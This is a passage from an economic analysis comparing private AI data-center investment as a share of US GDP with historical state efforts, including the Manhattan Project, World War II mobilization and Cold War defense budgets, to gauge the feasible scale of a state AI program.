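Investment would also have to keep rising for years. If it was about 1.2 percent of GDP in 2025 and 2.5 percent in 2026, as other estimates suggest, it would have to average about 4.2 percent over the remaining six years for the whole period to average 3.63 percent. That is close to the level of railroad investment in its peak years, and AI investment would have to stay there for longer than railroad investment ever did. So the 3.63 percent figure is better read as the cost of carrying out a large part of the current plans than as a forecast of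 what companies will spend.

### What companies have spent so far

Five companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle) account for most private AI spending. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, their combined capital expenditure rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025, and projections for 2026 exceeded $800 billion. Wachter and Wachter collected slightly lower figures from the companies' filings and forecasts.

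| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure of the five companies ($bn) | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| As a share of US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

The two sources differ partly because Wachter and Wachter used companies' fiscal years, which end in June for Microsoft and in May for Oracle, so their figures lag when spending is rising quickly. Their 2027 figure is much less certain than the others because no company had issued formal guidance for that year.

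These totals overstate American AI investment in two ways. They are worldwide, so expressing them as a share of US GDP counts some data centers in Europe and Asia. They also include warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing. The five companies were already spending about $150 billion a year in 2022 and 2023, before the current surge. If none of that earlier spending was for AI and it has continued at the same level, the AI part of the 2026 forecast would be about $600 billion, or 1.9 percent of GDP. But the table omits smaller builders. The AI company xAI and four firms that rent out computing power spent another $38 billion in 2025.

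National statistics avoid the problem of location because they count only spending within the country. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) put US spending on data centers, computers and communications equipment at about $840 billion a year, or roughly 2.5 percent of GDP. This is very close to the share for the five companies, but partly by coincidence, since it leaves out their foreign data centers and includes laptops unrelated to AI. To isolate the boom, Furman subtracted the 2015 to 2022 trend, which left 1.3 percent of GDP in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI similarly counts only above-trend spending on computers, then adds data center construction and its own estimate for networking equipment.

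Furman assumed that 75 percent of the additional spending went to imports, or about 1 percentage point of the 1.3 percent of GDP. Imports account for close to 90 percent of spending on computers, 80 percent on communications equipment and only about 10 percent on construction.

| What the figure counts in 2026 | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|
| All capital expenditure by the five companies, worldwide | 2.4% |
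| All US spending on data centers, computers and communications equipment | 2.5% |
| The part of that US spending above its 2015–2022 trend | 1.3% |
| The part above trend that paid for American production | 0.3% |

The row that includes imports is the better measure of how much computing power the country is acquiring, since a foreign chip computes as well as a domestic one. The row without imports shows how much American labor and plant the boom takes up, and on that measure it is no bigger than the Manhattan Project was in 1944. Unlike the Manhattan Project, the AI boom draws heavily on foreign factories, which is one reason it has grown so quickly without straining the economy more. In Furman's simulation with the Federal Reserve's economic model, the data center boom had by itself raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent.

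Reliance on imported chips also limits what a government could do in an emergency. A DX priority rating might give the state first claim on chips that an American company had already ordered, but it could not make a foreign factory produce more.

Some signs suggest that the boom is squeezing other investment. Private investment excluding computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Construction of offices, factories and other commercial buildings, excluding data centers and power, fell 13 percent in a year after adjusting for costs. Higher interest rates probably account for some of this. Factory construction fell 22 percent, but it is unclear from these figures how much of that decline is related to AI.

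### Whether the spending will last

AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026. The Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5 percent on November 5, leaving it about 12 percent below its October record, The Next Web reported that month in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...*. Four days later, Furman wrote that forecasts for AI construction had kept rising until then but that recent events might change them.

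A fall in share prices matters more now than it would have a few years ago, when the five companies paid for data centers out of their profits. In 2026, by Van Nieuwerburgh's account, their capital expenditure was on course to exceed the cash from their operations for the first time. They increasingly rely on leases, joint ventures and private lenders, and these arrangements already involve about $1.4 trillion of debt. Lenders who lose confidence can stop the next project, as Cooke's creditors did in 1873. However, the largest technology companies are far more profitable than the railroads were, and most of the new debt is long-term. Still, the 2026 forecasts predate the fall in share prices, and the estimate for 2027 deserves less weight than it did in the summer.

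Furman also simulated a bust. If the data center boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, which would not be a recession. He added that this is one model, and that it assumes a boom and a bust have equal and opposite effects, which the history of railroads gives some reason to doubt.

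### What the investment implies about expected returns

Companies spend this much because they expect it to be profitable. Wachter and Wachter used the spending to infer how large a productivity gain the companies must expect. In their model, the AI sector's output is Y = z^(1−α) × K^α, where K is its capital, z is its productivity and α is the share of output that goes to the owners of capital. Companies add capital until the last dollar earns just enough to cover the required return and the wear on the equipment, so the best amount of capital is proportional to productivity. If productivity triples, companies will want three times as much capital and will invest heavily until they have it.

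Economists can observe investment but not expected productivity, so Wachter and Wachter inferred the expected productivity from the investment. To justify the investment they estimate for 2027, productivity in the AI sector would have to rise to about 2.7 times its earlier level. That jump alone would add 5 percentage points to GDP growth between now and 2030. They then allowed for further jumps of the same size, with a 50 percent chance in each of two years. Across these scenarios, the additional growth by 2030 ranges from 5 to 58 percentage points, and AI makes up 8 to 39 percent of the economy.

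Even the bottom of that range is far above some other forecasts. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu built an estimate from the separate tasks that AI can do and concluded that AI would raise productivity across the economy by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years.

The calculation is useful mainly for showing what companies must believe, because it assumes that the last dollar they invest will break even, which is the point in dispute. Investors who bought railroad bonds in 1872 also expected to make money, and the same method would have produced a forecast as optimistic as they were. Ahamed offers a reason why companies might overspend even if they understood the risk. Each believes that the winners will earn enormous rewards, so each has an incentive to keep investing even though they know that together they are building too much. If he is right, the true gain in productivity could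 be well below 2.7. The estimate could also be too low, because Wachter and Wachter treat all $155 billion of the 2022 spending as AI investment. If some of it went on warehouses, AI capital has grown faster than they assume.

### What this means for a state program

Private AI investment is a much larger share of GDP than the Manhattan Project or Apollo was at its peak. Even by the cautious measure, which counts only investment above trend, it is 1.3 percent of GDP, about three times the 0.4 percent that each project reached. A state AI program at 0.4 percent of GDP would now cost a little under $130 billion a year. The five companies' forecast spending for 2026 was about six times that amount, and the forecast increase for the year, $374 billion, was nearly three times the cost of such a program.

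No company was building an atomic bomb in 1942 or planning to land people on the Moon in 1961, so the government's budget was nearly the whole national effort. A government AI program at 0.4 percent of GDP, by contrast, would add about a sixth to what five companies already spend, or less if it displaced some of their purchases.

A government spending 0.4 percent of GDP could still get a lot for its money by concentrating it on a single training run, while companies divide theirs between training, serving customers and other uses. But 0.4 percent would be far too little to give it more computing power than the private sector. For that, it would need to spend a much larger share of GDP or control what companies have already built. If a crash returned private investment to its 2022 level of 0.6 percent of GDP, a 0.4 percent program would make the government the largest single buyer in the market.

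## What wartime national accounts show about World War II

At the height of World War II, the United States spent roughly 40 percent of its GDP on defense, about a hundred times the share spent on the Manhattan Project in the same year. The exact figure depends on the official source. Budget tables show what the government paid out in each fiscal year, which then ran from July to June. The national accounts, which the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles to calculate GDP, show defense spending by calendar year.

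The budget figures below come from the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Outlays by Superfunction and Function*. The calendar-year shares are defense spending from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Government consumption expenditures and gross investment* divided by GDP from DBnomics' *Gross domestic product (line 1)*, a copy of the bureau's series.

| Year | Budget outlays, fiscal year ($bn) | Share of GDP | National accounts, calendar year ($bn) | Share of GDP |
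|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | – | – | 1.7 | 1.8% |
| 1940 | 1.7 | 1.7% | 2.8 | 2.7% |
| 1941 | 6.4 | 5.6% | 15.4 | 11.9% |
| 1942 | 25.7 | 17.8% | 53.5 | 32.2% |
| 1943 | 66.7 | 37.0% | 86.8 | 42.7% |
| 1944 | 79.1 | 37.8% | 97.3 | 43.3% |
| 1945 | 83.0 | 37.5% | 84.8 | 37.2% |
| 1946 | 42.7 | 19.2% | 28.0 | 12.3% |

The choice between fiscal and calendar years matters most when spending was changing quickly. Fiscal 1942 began five months before the attack on Pearl Harbor, so its share is little more than half the share for calendar 1942. The calendar-year figures are better for judging how fast defense spending rose, which was from under 3 percent of GDP to almost a third in two years.

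### Why published peaks differ

| What the figure counts | Peak share |
|---|---|
| Cost of the war above prewar defense spending, fiscal 1945 | 35.8% of GDP |
| Defense outlays, fiscal 1944 | 37.8% of GDP |
| The same outlays with an older estimate of GDP | 39.2% of GDP |
| Defense in the national accounts, 1944, older estimate | 41.9% of GNP |
| Defense in the national accounts, 1944, current estimate | 43.3% of GDP |
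| All federal outlays, fiscal 1943 and 1944 | 43.6% of GDP |
| Purchases by all levels of government, 1944 | 48.4% of GDP |
| Military spending, 1944 | 54% of net national product |

The gap between 37.8 and 43.3 percent must arise because the two sources measure different things, since the difference between fiscal and calendar years does not explain it. Fiscal 1944 covered the second half of 1943 and the first half of 1944, and defense took about 43 percent of GDP in both calendar years. BEA's figures for 1943 and 1944 average $92 billion, $13 billion more than the budget outlays. BEA includes depreciation on weapons and bases the government already owned, which is a cost but not a payment, and this probably accounts for much of the gap. The budget table also lists some war spending under other headings. Transportation outlays, for example, rose from $0.4 billion in fiscal 1941 to $3.9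 billion in fiscal 1944, probably because of merchant shipping.

Using gross national product (GNP) instead of GDP makes almost no difference. GNP counts what a country's residents and companies produce at home and abroad. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross National Product* puts GNP at $224.8 billion in 1944, when GDP was $224.4 billion.

Revisions to GDP matter more. The fiscal 1997 budget tables, on the government archive govinfo, put GDP at $201.7 billion for fiscal 1944, which makes the same defense outlays 39.2 percent of GDP. Later editions used a higher GDP, which also lowered the peak for all federal outlays from 45.3 percent, the figure in govinfo's *Outlays by Superfunction and Function*, to 43.6 percent.

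The highest figure in the table uses a smaller denominator, net national product, which leaves out depreciation. *Resource mobilization for World War II* (Harrison 1988) used a version that also leaves out sales taxes and similar charges. Together these exclusions came to more than a fifth of American GNP in wartime. The lowest figure comes from the Congressional Research Service, which subtracted average prewar defense spending.

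For comparing the war with a state program's budget, 37.8 percent is the better figure because it counts only money the government paid out. The St. Louis Fed's *Which War Saw the Highest Defense Spending?* (2020) gives more than 40 percent for 1943 and 1944, which is also correct but is based on the national accounts.

### Other countries and their foreign supplies

*The economics of World War II* (Harrison, 1998) shows that the United States devoted a smaller share of its output to the war than most of the other major powers. Harrison's figures give military spending as a percentage of national income, at the prices of the time except for the Soviet Union, where he used 1937 prices.

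| Country | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 2 | 11 | 31 | 42 | 42 |
| Britain | 15 | 44 | 53 | 52 | 55 | 53 |
| Soviet Union | – | 17 | 28 | 61 | 61 | 53 |
| Germany | 23 | 40 | 52 | 64 | 70 | – |
| Japan | 22 | 22 | 27 | 33 | 43 | 76 |
| Italy | 8 | 12 | 23 | 22 | 21 | – |

A country can spend 70 percent of its national income on war partly because it can use more than it produces, if it receives goods from abroad without sending anything back. By Harrison's earlier estimates, German military spending in 1943 equaled 76 percent of net national product, but net imports, mostly from conquered countries, covered 16 points of that. The war therefore took only about 60 percent of Germany's own output, leaving about 40 percent for civilians. By 1944 Germany also had 7.5 million prisoners of war and forced laborers from abroad, whose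 work is not counted as an import.

Britain and the Soviet Union received much of their outside help through Lend-Lease, the American program that supplied allies with weapons, food and other goods. In 1943 the Soviet Union used resources worth 76 percent of its net national product for the war, and the part it supplied itself was worth 58 percent of net national product. For Britain, the figures were 57 and 47 percent. Over the whole war, Britain's net imports were worth more than a year of its prewar national income.

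The United States, which supplied these transfers, put 54 percent of its net national product into the war in 1944 but used only 47 percent for its own forces. Measured by what each country supplied from its own output, the United States made a larger effort than Britain, contrary to what historians had generally believed. Adding up the Allies' official military budgets would count Lend-Lease goods twice, because both the United States and the recipients recorded them as military spending.

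A high share can also result from a shrinking economy. Soviet output fell by 44 percent between 1940 and 1942 as Germany overran the west of the country. The Soviet Union more than tripled the share of its own output that it spent on the war, from 20 to 66 percent, but the amount it spent did not quite double. Japan's share reached 76 percent in a last effort that ended in economic collapse. These countries were fighting for survival, and some could not have sustained such spending much longer.

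### What the money bought

American defense spending moved from construction to weapons, then increasingly to the running costs of a very large force. The table below splits BEA's totals using the DBnomics series *National defense (line 3)*, which covers investment, and *National defense (line 8)*, which appears to cover construction.

| US defense spending ($bn) | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 |
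|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 3.6 | 10.3 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Other investment, mostly weapons, ships and vehicles | 3.8 | 16.1 | 32.3 | 34.3 | 22.3 |
| Pay, ammunition, food, fuel, transport and depreciation | 8.0 | 27.1 | 48.7 | 60.5 | 60.8 |
| Total | 15.4 | 53.5 | 86.8 | 97.3 | 84.8 |

Construction peaked in 1942 at 6.2 percent of GDP and fell to 1.1 percent by 1944.

Ammunition belongs in the last row because the forces used it up, so the investment rows understate what the country spent on arms. Raymond Goldsmith, an economist who had worked on planning at the War Production Board, estimated that the United States produced $42 billion of combat munitions in 1944, equal to 43 percent of that year's defense spending. According to Harrison, the country spent $2.40 on munitions that year for every dollar of military pay. If both figures count munitions the same way, pay was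 about $17.5 billion, or 18 percent of defense spending, though it was probably somewhat higher because Goldsmith counted only combat munitions. Construction took about 3 percent, leaving roughly a third for food, clothing, fuel, transport, civilian staff and depreciation.

Other definitions give a very different split. Govinfo's *Major Public Physical Capital Investment Outlays in Percentage Terms* puts defense capital at 30.3 percent of GDP in fiscal 1943, compared with 18.8 percent for calendar 1943 in BEA's investment figures. The budget definition probably includes ammunition and supplies, so it is a poor guide to how much lasting equipment the country acquired.

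Countries also divided their war spending differently between munitions and military pay. In 1942 the United States spent almost four times as much on munitions as on pay, while Germany spent slightly less on munitions than on pay. In 1943 Germany devoted a much larger share of its income to the war than the United States did, but by Goldsmith's estimate it produced only about a third as many munitions.

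### Single programs within the war

No single weapon accounted for more than a small part of this money. The Congressional Research Service put the total military cost of the war to the United States at $296 billion, not counting veterans' benefits, interest or aid to allies. The B-29 bomber, usually described as the most expensive weapon of the war, cost roughly $3 billion, or 1.0 percent of that total. The Manhattan Project cost $1.9 billion through 1945, or 0.6 percent. The entire cost of the B-29 equaled 1.3 percent of 1944 GDP, but the work took several years, so its peak-year share must have been lower.

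Most weapons spending went to producing many different types in large numbers. Between 1941 and August 1945, American factories and shipyards produced 192,000 combat aircraft, almost 100,000 tanks and self-propelled guns, and about 8,800 major naval vessels, according to Harrison.

Lists of great national projects sometimes include both World War II and projects that were part of it. Tunguz's table, for example, lists the war at 37.8 percent of GDP, a few rows above the Manhattan Project, whose cost is already included in the war figure. His percentage matches the official one, but the amounts he gives for spending ($63 billion) and GDP ($175 billion) are both well below the official amounts and would produce 36 percent.

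### Where the resources came from

Growth in output supplied much of the American war effort. Harrison calculated that real output rose by about half between 1939 and 1944, enough to supply two-thirds of the increase in war spending. The Depression had left factories idle and millions of people without work, so the country could produce far more without first building new plants or taking workers from other jobs.

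Unemployed workers met only part of the wartime demand for labor. According to Higgs's *Wartime Prosperity?* (1992), the share of the labor force in the armed forces, defense agencies and arms industries rose from 1.8 percent in fiscal 1940 to 40.3 percent in fiscal 1944, an increase of 38.5 points. Unemployment fell by 14.4 points, from 15.7 to 1.3 percent, which accounts for a little over a third of the increase. The other 24 points came from a fall in the share doing civilian work. The number of civilian workers fell by less than this suggests, because the labor force also grew.

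The American economy has much less slack today. Unemployment was a little over 4 percent in 2025. Reducing it to the wartime low would put about 3 percent of the labor force to work, and if those people produced as much as the average worker, output would rise by about 3 percent. Relative to GDP, that is several times what a program the size of the Manhattan Project would need, but less than a tenth of the 1944 war effort. Few of the unemployed would have the skills to design chips or run a data center, so a very large AI program would have to hire most of its staff away from other employers.

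The government paid for the war with higher taxes and heavy borrowing. Federal receipts rose from 6.8 percent of GDP in fiscal 1940 to 20.9 percent in fiscal 1944, according to figures from the St. Louis Fed. Receipts covered only 30 percent of federal outlays in fiscal 1943, when the deficit reached 30.3 percent of GDP. By fiscal 1945 they covered nearly half. The government borrowed the rest by selling war bonds to households and other securities to banks and investors. Federal debt held by the public rose from 42 percent of GDP in 1941 to 109 percent in 1946.

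Borrowing let the government delay raising taxes, but nearly everything the armed forces used in 1943 still had to come from what the country was producing at the time. People who bought war bonds put off some spending until after the war, which left more goods for the military. Rationing and controls freed up goods more directly.

Purchases by all levels of government rose from 15.1 percent of GDP in 1940 to 48.4 percent in 1944, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic product*. The share left for household consumption, private investment and net exports fell from 85 to 52 percent. Private investment shrank because the government restricted home building and diverted machinery and metals to war work. Consumption is harder to judge. Harrison wrote that it kept rising throughout the war. In an article for the Future of Freedom Foundation, a libertarian organization,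 Higgs argued instead that civilian consumption and investment together fell for two years after 1941 and were still below their 1941 level when the war ended.

### The dispute over wartime GDP

The disagreement is partly about whether weapons should count as output. Before the war, American statisticians relied on national income, which treated defense as an input to other production. This measure was useless for judging whether the country could produce the weapons President Roosevelt wanted. The College of Coastal Georgia's *How GDP Came to Be, Part Three* explains that the Commerce Department hurried to complete a new measure, gross national product (GNP), which counted all final products, including weapons. The department produced the first GNP estimate in January 1942, in time to help assess a proposed defense budget of $56 billion for 1943.

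Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national income accounting, thought that the Commerce Department's figures overstated wartime growth, partly because of prices. Officials and contractors agreed on weapons prices, and price controls hid some of the inflation elsewhere. Munitions also became cheaper relative to other goods as the war went on, so valuing later output at early prices made it look larger. Kuznets adjusted for overpriced war production and left out the pay and upkeep of the armed forces. Higgs compared Kuznets's results with the official ones.

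| Real output (1939 = 100) | 1941 | 1943 | 1944 | 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, 1990 estimate | 127 | 178 | 193 | 153 |
| Kuznets, revised estimate | 122 | 133 | 136 | 151 |
| Kuznets, peacetime definition | 122 | 118 | 122 | 147 |
| Higgs, excluding all military spending | 119 | 102 | 105 | 145 |

Kuznets's peacetime definition counts government spending only if it supplies consumers or adds to the stock of capital, which includes durable military equipment. He argued that this definition did not suit the war years because, in a "life and death struggle," winning was as valid a purpose of economic activity as the welfare of consumers, though only for a short time. Higgs replied that defense is a form of upkeep, and that needing more of it in wartime does not make it a final product. On that view, the economy peaked in 1941, shrank by 14 percent in two years and recovered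 fully only after the war.

Higgs also made a more radical objection, which he repeated in an essay for the Independent Institute, another libertarian organization. GDP adds up very different goods by their prices, which makes sense only if markets set those prices. In his view, the government controlled so much of the wartime economy that its prices were arbitrary, so the GDP figures have no sound basis.

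Higgs is right that official growth figures are a poor measure of how well civilians lived. The estimates of growth from 1939 to 1944 in his comparison run from 5 to 93 percent, too wide a range to support a precise claim about wartime prosperity. But his measure doesn't show how much of an economy a government could redirect. A forecaster estimating that should count the weapons, because making them took workers and factories.

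The share of GDP is also much less sensitive to prices than the growth rate is. If the government paid 20 percent too much for everything it bought for defense in 1944, correcting the prices would lower defense spending from $97 billion to $81 billion and GDP by the same amount, so the share would fall only from 43 to 39 percent. Harrison's estimates also vary little with the prices used. He reported 41.9 percent of GNP at the prices of the time and 39.9 percent at 1939 prices, and his later comparison gives 45 percent at 1958 prices.

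The labor figures provide a check that does not depend on prices. About 40 percent of the labor force was in the military or in defense work in fiscal 1944, almost the same as the war's share of GDP. It is therefore safe to say that the war took about two-fifths of the American economy, even though economists disagree about how large that economy was.

### What a share of 40 percent measures

In an economy of just under $32 trillion, the budget peak of 37.8 percent of GDP would be about $12 trillion a year, 16 times what the five largest AI spenders planned to invest in 2026. No single technology could use that much. In 1944 the money supported 11.4 million people in uniform and paid for thousands of kinds of goods, most of which companies already knew how to make.

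The investment part of the war budget, which reached 18.8 percent of GDP in 1943, is closer to what an AI program would buy because it consists of buildings and equipment. But it covered ships, aircraft, tanks and bases, and it drew on idle capacity that the United States no longer has. Field (2018) argued in *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* that wartime mass production had little relevance even to the American economy of the late 1940s, because the mix of goods and the costs of making them were unique to the war.

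The wartime share of GDP measures how much of an economy a government can devote to fighting a war, which is different from how much it will spend on one technology.

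## What defense budgets show about spending sustained for years

American defense spending fell from 37.5 percent of GDP in fiscal 1945 to 3.6 percent in fiscal 1948. It then rose again and stayed high for four decades, and that period is the best record of how much spending American taxpayers will tolerate year after year. Nothing comparable had happened in peacetime before the Cold War; in 1930 the whole federal government spent 3.4 percent of GDP.

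The figures below for 1948 to 1958 come from the Office of Management and Budget's *Historical Tables*, the White House's record of federal spending since 1940. Later figures come from Air & Space Forces Magazine (2026), which reprints a newer edition of those tables. The newer edition uses higher GDP estimates, so its shares are slightly lower. For example, the 1968 share is 9.2 percent instead of 9.5 percent.

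| Fiscal year | Point in the record | Defense outlays as share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 | Low after World War II | 3.6% |
| 1953 | Korean War peak | 14.2% |
| 1958 | Late 1950s | 10.2% |
| 1965 | Before the Vietnam buildup | 7.2% |
| 1968 | Vietnam War peak | 9.2% |
| 1979 | Low after Vietnam | 4.6% |
| 1986 | Peak of the 1980s buildup | 6.0% |
| 1999 | Low after the Cold War | 2.9% |
| 2010 | Peak during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan | 4.6% |
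| 2025 | Latest full year | 2.9% |

The defense burden was clearly above 10 percent of GDP for only four years, from 1952 to 1955. It was almost exactly 10 percent for the next four, and the newer GDP estimates would probably put those years just below 10 percent. It averaged 9.5 percent from 1951 to 1971 and was above 7 percent in all 21 of those years. It was above 5 percent from 1951 to 1975 and again from 1982 to 1991, but has not been since.

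Each peak was lower than the one before. The Vietnam peak was about two-thirds of the Korean peak, and the 1980s peak was about two-thirds of the Vietnam peak. The 4.6 percent of 2010 is therefore a better guide than the 14.2 percent of 1953 to what Congress would support today.

Most of this decline came from economic growth. After adjusting for inflation, the United States spent about as much on defense in 1968 as in 1953, but the share was a third lower.

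### How the United States paid for it

Federal receipts mostly stayed between 15 and 20 percent of GDP after World War II, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Introduction to the Historical Tables*. Defense took 69 percent of federal outlays in 1953. Total outlays were about 20 percent of GDP in both 1953 and 1979, but between those years defense fell by more than 9 percentage points of GDP, and payments to individuals, such as pensions and health benefits, rose by almost 7. Defense's falling share of GDP thus made room for most of the growth in social spending.

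The government also reduced its debt relative to GDP while defense spending was high. Debt held by the public fell from its wartime peak of more than 100 percent of GDP to 23 percent in 1974 because the economy grew faster than the debt. During the 1980s buildup, however, Congress cut taxes while defense spending rose, and debt went from 25 percent of GDP in 1981 to 47 percent in 1992.

A new buildup would start from a worse fiscal position than earlier ones. Debt held by the public was 97 percent of GDP in 2023, and entitlement spending rose from 5.7 percent of GDP in 1962 to 14.2 percent in 2025. Raising defense spending back to 7 percent of GDP would cost about $1.3 trillion more a year, and the government no longer has a large defense budget to cut to pay for it.

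### Current spending and the 2027 request

SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks military spending worldwide, puts U.S. military spending in 2025 at 3.1 percent of GDP rather than 2.9 percent. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *The United States Spends More on Defense Than the Next 6 Countries* attributes SIPRI's higher total largely to military pensions and some spending on international affairs. The foundation also reports that the Congressional Budget Office expects defense spending to fall from 2.8 percent of GDP in 2026 to 2.4 percent in 2036.

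The administration requested $1.5 trillion for defense in 2027, an increase of 44 percent, according to the Office of Management and Budget. That would be about 4.7 percent of 2026 GDP, but the official estimate of defense outlays in 2027 is 3.1 percent of GDP because the military takes years to spend new money. The request includes the $350 billion proposal that would partly pay for drones and AI infrastructure. CBO expects that proposal to produce $335 billion of outlays from 2027 to 2036. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Defense Funding Put in Context* estimates that much or most of the $173 billion in defense money from the 2025 reconciliation act remained unspent.

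### Estimates of the Soviet burden

Estimates of Soviet defense spending differ by a factor of six. *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?* (Harrison, 2003) compares the main ones for 1980.

| Estimate for 1980 | Billion rubles | Share of GNP |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet budget as published at the time | 17.1 | 2.8% |
| SIPRI | 48.7 | 7.9% |
| Soviet budget on the basis officials adopted in 1989 | 48.9 | 7.9% |
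| Dmitri Steinberg, independent scholar | 81.2 | 13.1% |
| CIA | 94 | 15.2% |
| William T. Lee, former CIA employee and critic | 93–106 | 15.0–17.1% |
| US Defense Intelligence Agency | 96–107 | 15.5–17.3% |

The published Soviet defense budget was false, staying between 17 and 18 billion rubles throughout the 1970s and early 1980s and covering mainly the upkeep of the forces. Officials recorded weapons and military research as spending on the civilian economy, apparently to help the Soviet position in arms control talks. According to NATO's *Western Estimates of Defence Expenditure in Communist Countries*, communist governments published a single figure with no breakdown, so a change in that figure did not necessarily mean a change in military spending.

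The state also set prices in favor of its own forces. Harrison cites an estimate that a ruble in the defense budget bought three to four times as much machinery as a civilian ruble, because subsidies hid part of the cost in other budgets. Even a truthfully reported defense budget would therefore have understated the burden.

The size of the economy was uncertain too. The Soviet statistical office put 1980 GNP at 619 billion rubles, but two former officials later gave 661.9 billion, which Harrison suspects was a typing error. Using the higher figure lowers the 1989-basis estimate of defense spending from 7.9 to 7.4 percent of GNP.

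The CIA disregarded Soviet budgets and used intelligence to estimate the quantity of each military resource. Its analysts multiplied each quantity by what a unit would have cost in dollars, added up the results, and converted the total to rubles, using Soviet prices where they knew them. Lee and the economist Steven Rosefielde objected that the CIA missed some items and mistook improvements in weapons for inflation. In the best-known case, intelligence sources supplied a Soviet figure of 50 billion rubles for 1970, more than twice the CIA's estimate. The agency raised its estimate but insisted that it would have done so anyway.

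Lee started from published statistics on the machine-building industry, subtracted what went to civilian users, and assumed that the military took the rest. This method is risky because a small error in either large total becomes a large error in the difference between them. Yet for 1980 the CIA's estimate falls within Lee's range. The argument was bitter mainly because of the conclusions each side drew for American policy. Rosefielde believed that the United States was unprepared for war, while Lee believed that it should stop pursuing arms control because the Soviet economy had nothing left to mobilize.

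A document that surfaced in the early 1990s gives a much higher figure for Soviet defense spending in 1980, 165.6 billion rubles, which would be 27 percent of GNP, but it is too doubtful to use. An unknown sender mailed a photocopy to the economist Peter Wiles. Harrison thought the document might be genuine but could not confirm where it came from. Many of its numbers are also suspiciously neat. Upkeep of the forces, for instance, is exactly 40 percent of the five-year total.

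The 7.9 percent figure is probably too low, because the 1989 accounts it uses valued weapons at the low prices the military paid. Those accounts also left out items such as investment in arms factories, as most countries' defense accounts would. Including them would have raised the Soviet burden in 1989 from 8.6 to 10 percent of GNP. A range of 10 to 17 percent seems reasonable for the last decade of the Cold War.

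### Whether the burden ruined the Soviet economy

The case for blaming the Soviet collapse on military spending is weaker than it looks, though many writers have made it. The historian Segrillo, in *A questão do "fardo das despesas militares" na economia soviética*, calls military spending one of the most frequently raised points about the country's economic troubles in the 1980s.

Harrison distinguishes between a burden that slows growth and one that makes people poorer. If a state pays for weapons by cutting household consumption, people live worse, but the economy can grow as fast as before. If it cuts investment, growth slows for a time and then recovers, but output stays permanently lower than it would have been. Studies comparing many countries have found weak links or none between defense spending and growth. The Soviet Union may have been an exception, because replacing labor with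 machinery may have been harder in its planned economy than in a market economy.

A more specific version of the argument is about the arms race, but it fits the timing of the Soviet collapse poorly. The Soviet Union had to match American forces while also maintaining its factories and feeding its workers. If its economy grew more slowly than the American one, matching would take a rising share of output until the country could no longer do all three. But Mikhail Gorbachev reduced the military's demands in the late 1980s, and the economy still began to collapse in 1990. Harrison concluded that the burden must have mattered but that nobody knows quite how.

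The Soviet record is therefore poor evidence that spending 10 or 15 percent of GDP on defense breaks an economy. It is also poor evidence that a democracy could sustain such spending, since Soviet citizens had no say in it and most did not know how large it was.

### Israel, Russia and the NATO target

Israel is the clearest case of a democracy with very high military spending, which reached roughly 30 percent of GDP after the October 1973 war. Besides taxes, Israel relied on American grants and loans, which paid for much of the imported equipment, and on heavy government borrowing. Public debt grew to more than a year's GDP, and inflation reached about 400 percent in 1984, the year before a stabilization program. Defense was one of several causes, and its share of GDP eventually fell.

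Israel now spends a much smaller share of GDP on its military, even after two years of war. The share was 7.8 percent in 2025, according to SIPRI. American military aid that year was $3.8 billion, equal to about 8 percent of Israel's own military spending.

Russia spent an estimated $190 billion on its military in 2025, or 7.5 percent of GDP, close to the American share in 1965. This was 20 percent of all government spending, the highest proportion SIPRI has recorded for Russia. The estimate is uncertain for much the same reason as the Soviet estimates, since about 79 percent of Russia's national defense budget is now classified. Military spending rose 5.9 percent after inflation in 2025, the slowest increase since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

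In June 2025, NATO members agreed to spend 5 percent of GDP on defense by 2035. At least 3.5 percent is for core military spending, and the other 1.5 percent can go to related purposes, such as protecting critical infrastructure, preparing civilians for emergencies and strengthening the arms industry. Only two members, Poland at 4.5 percent and Latvia at 3.6 percent, spent more than 3.5 percent in 2025.

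The target is weak evidence of what members will spend. In 2014 they promised to reach 2 percent by 2024, but by SIPRI's count 9 of the 32 still fell short a year after the deadline. NATO has given little guidance on what counts as related spending, and Italy reportedly tried to include a bridge to Sicily. A government could plausibly count a data center as critical infrastructure or as part of its defense industry. Part of the 1.5 percent could then pay for AI without a new vote on an AI program, but the government might also just relabel data centers that someone was going to build anyway.

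### What defense budgets pay for

Most defense spending does not go to technology. Nearly half of American defense spending goes to personnel, according to Econofact, and most of the rest goes to weapons, research and testing. Total defense spending is 2.9 percent of GDP, which suggests that equipment and research together account for about 1 percent of GDP, and certainly less than 1.5 percent.

In 2025 the Department of the Air Force, which includes the Space Force, had $61.1 billion for procurement and $65.5 billion for research, development and testing. Together these came to about 0.4 percent of GDP, the same share as the Manhattan Project in 1944, but the money was spread over aircraft, missiles, satellites and much else.

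The Soviet forces put more of their budget into equipment. In the 1989 accounts, procurement and research made up 64 percent of defense spending, or about 5.4 percent of GNP, even at the low prices the military paid.

Rising costs also reduce what a given share of GDP can buy. AEI calculated that the total American defense cost per service member, including equipment and bases, has grown 2.7 percent a year faster than inflation since 1950. At that rate, the cost grows more than sevenfold in 75 years. A constant share of GDP would therefore leave little for a new program unless the forces shrank, as they have.

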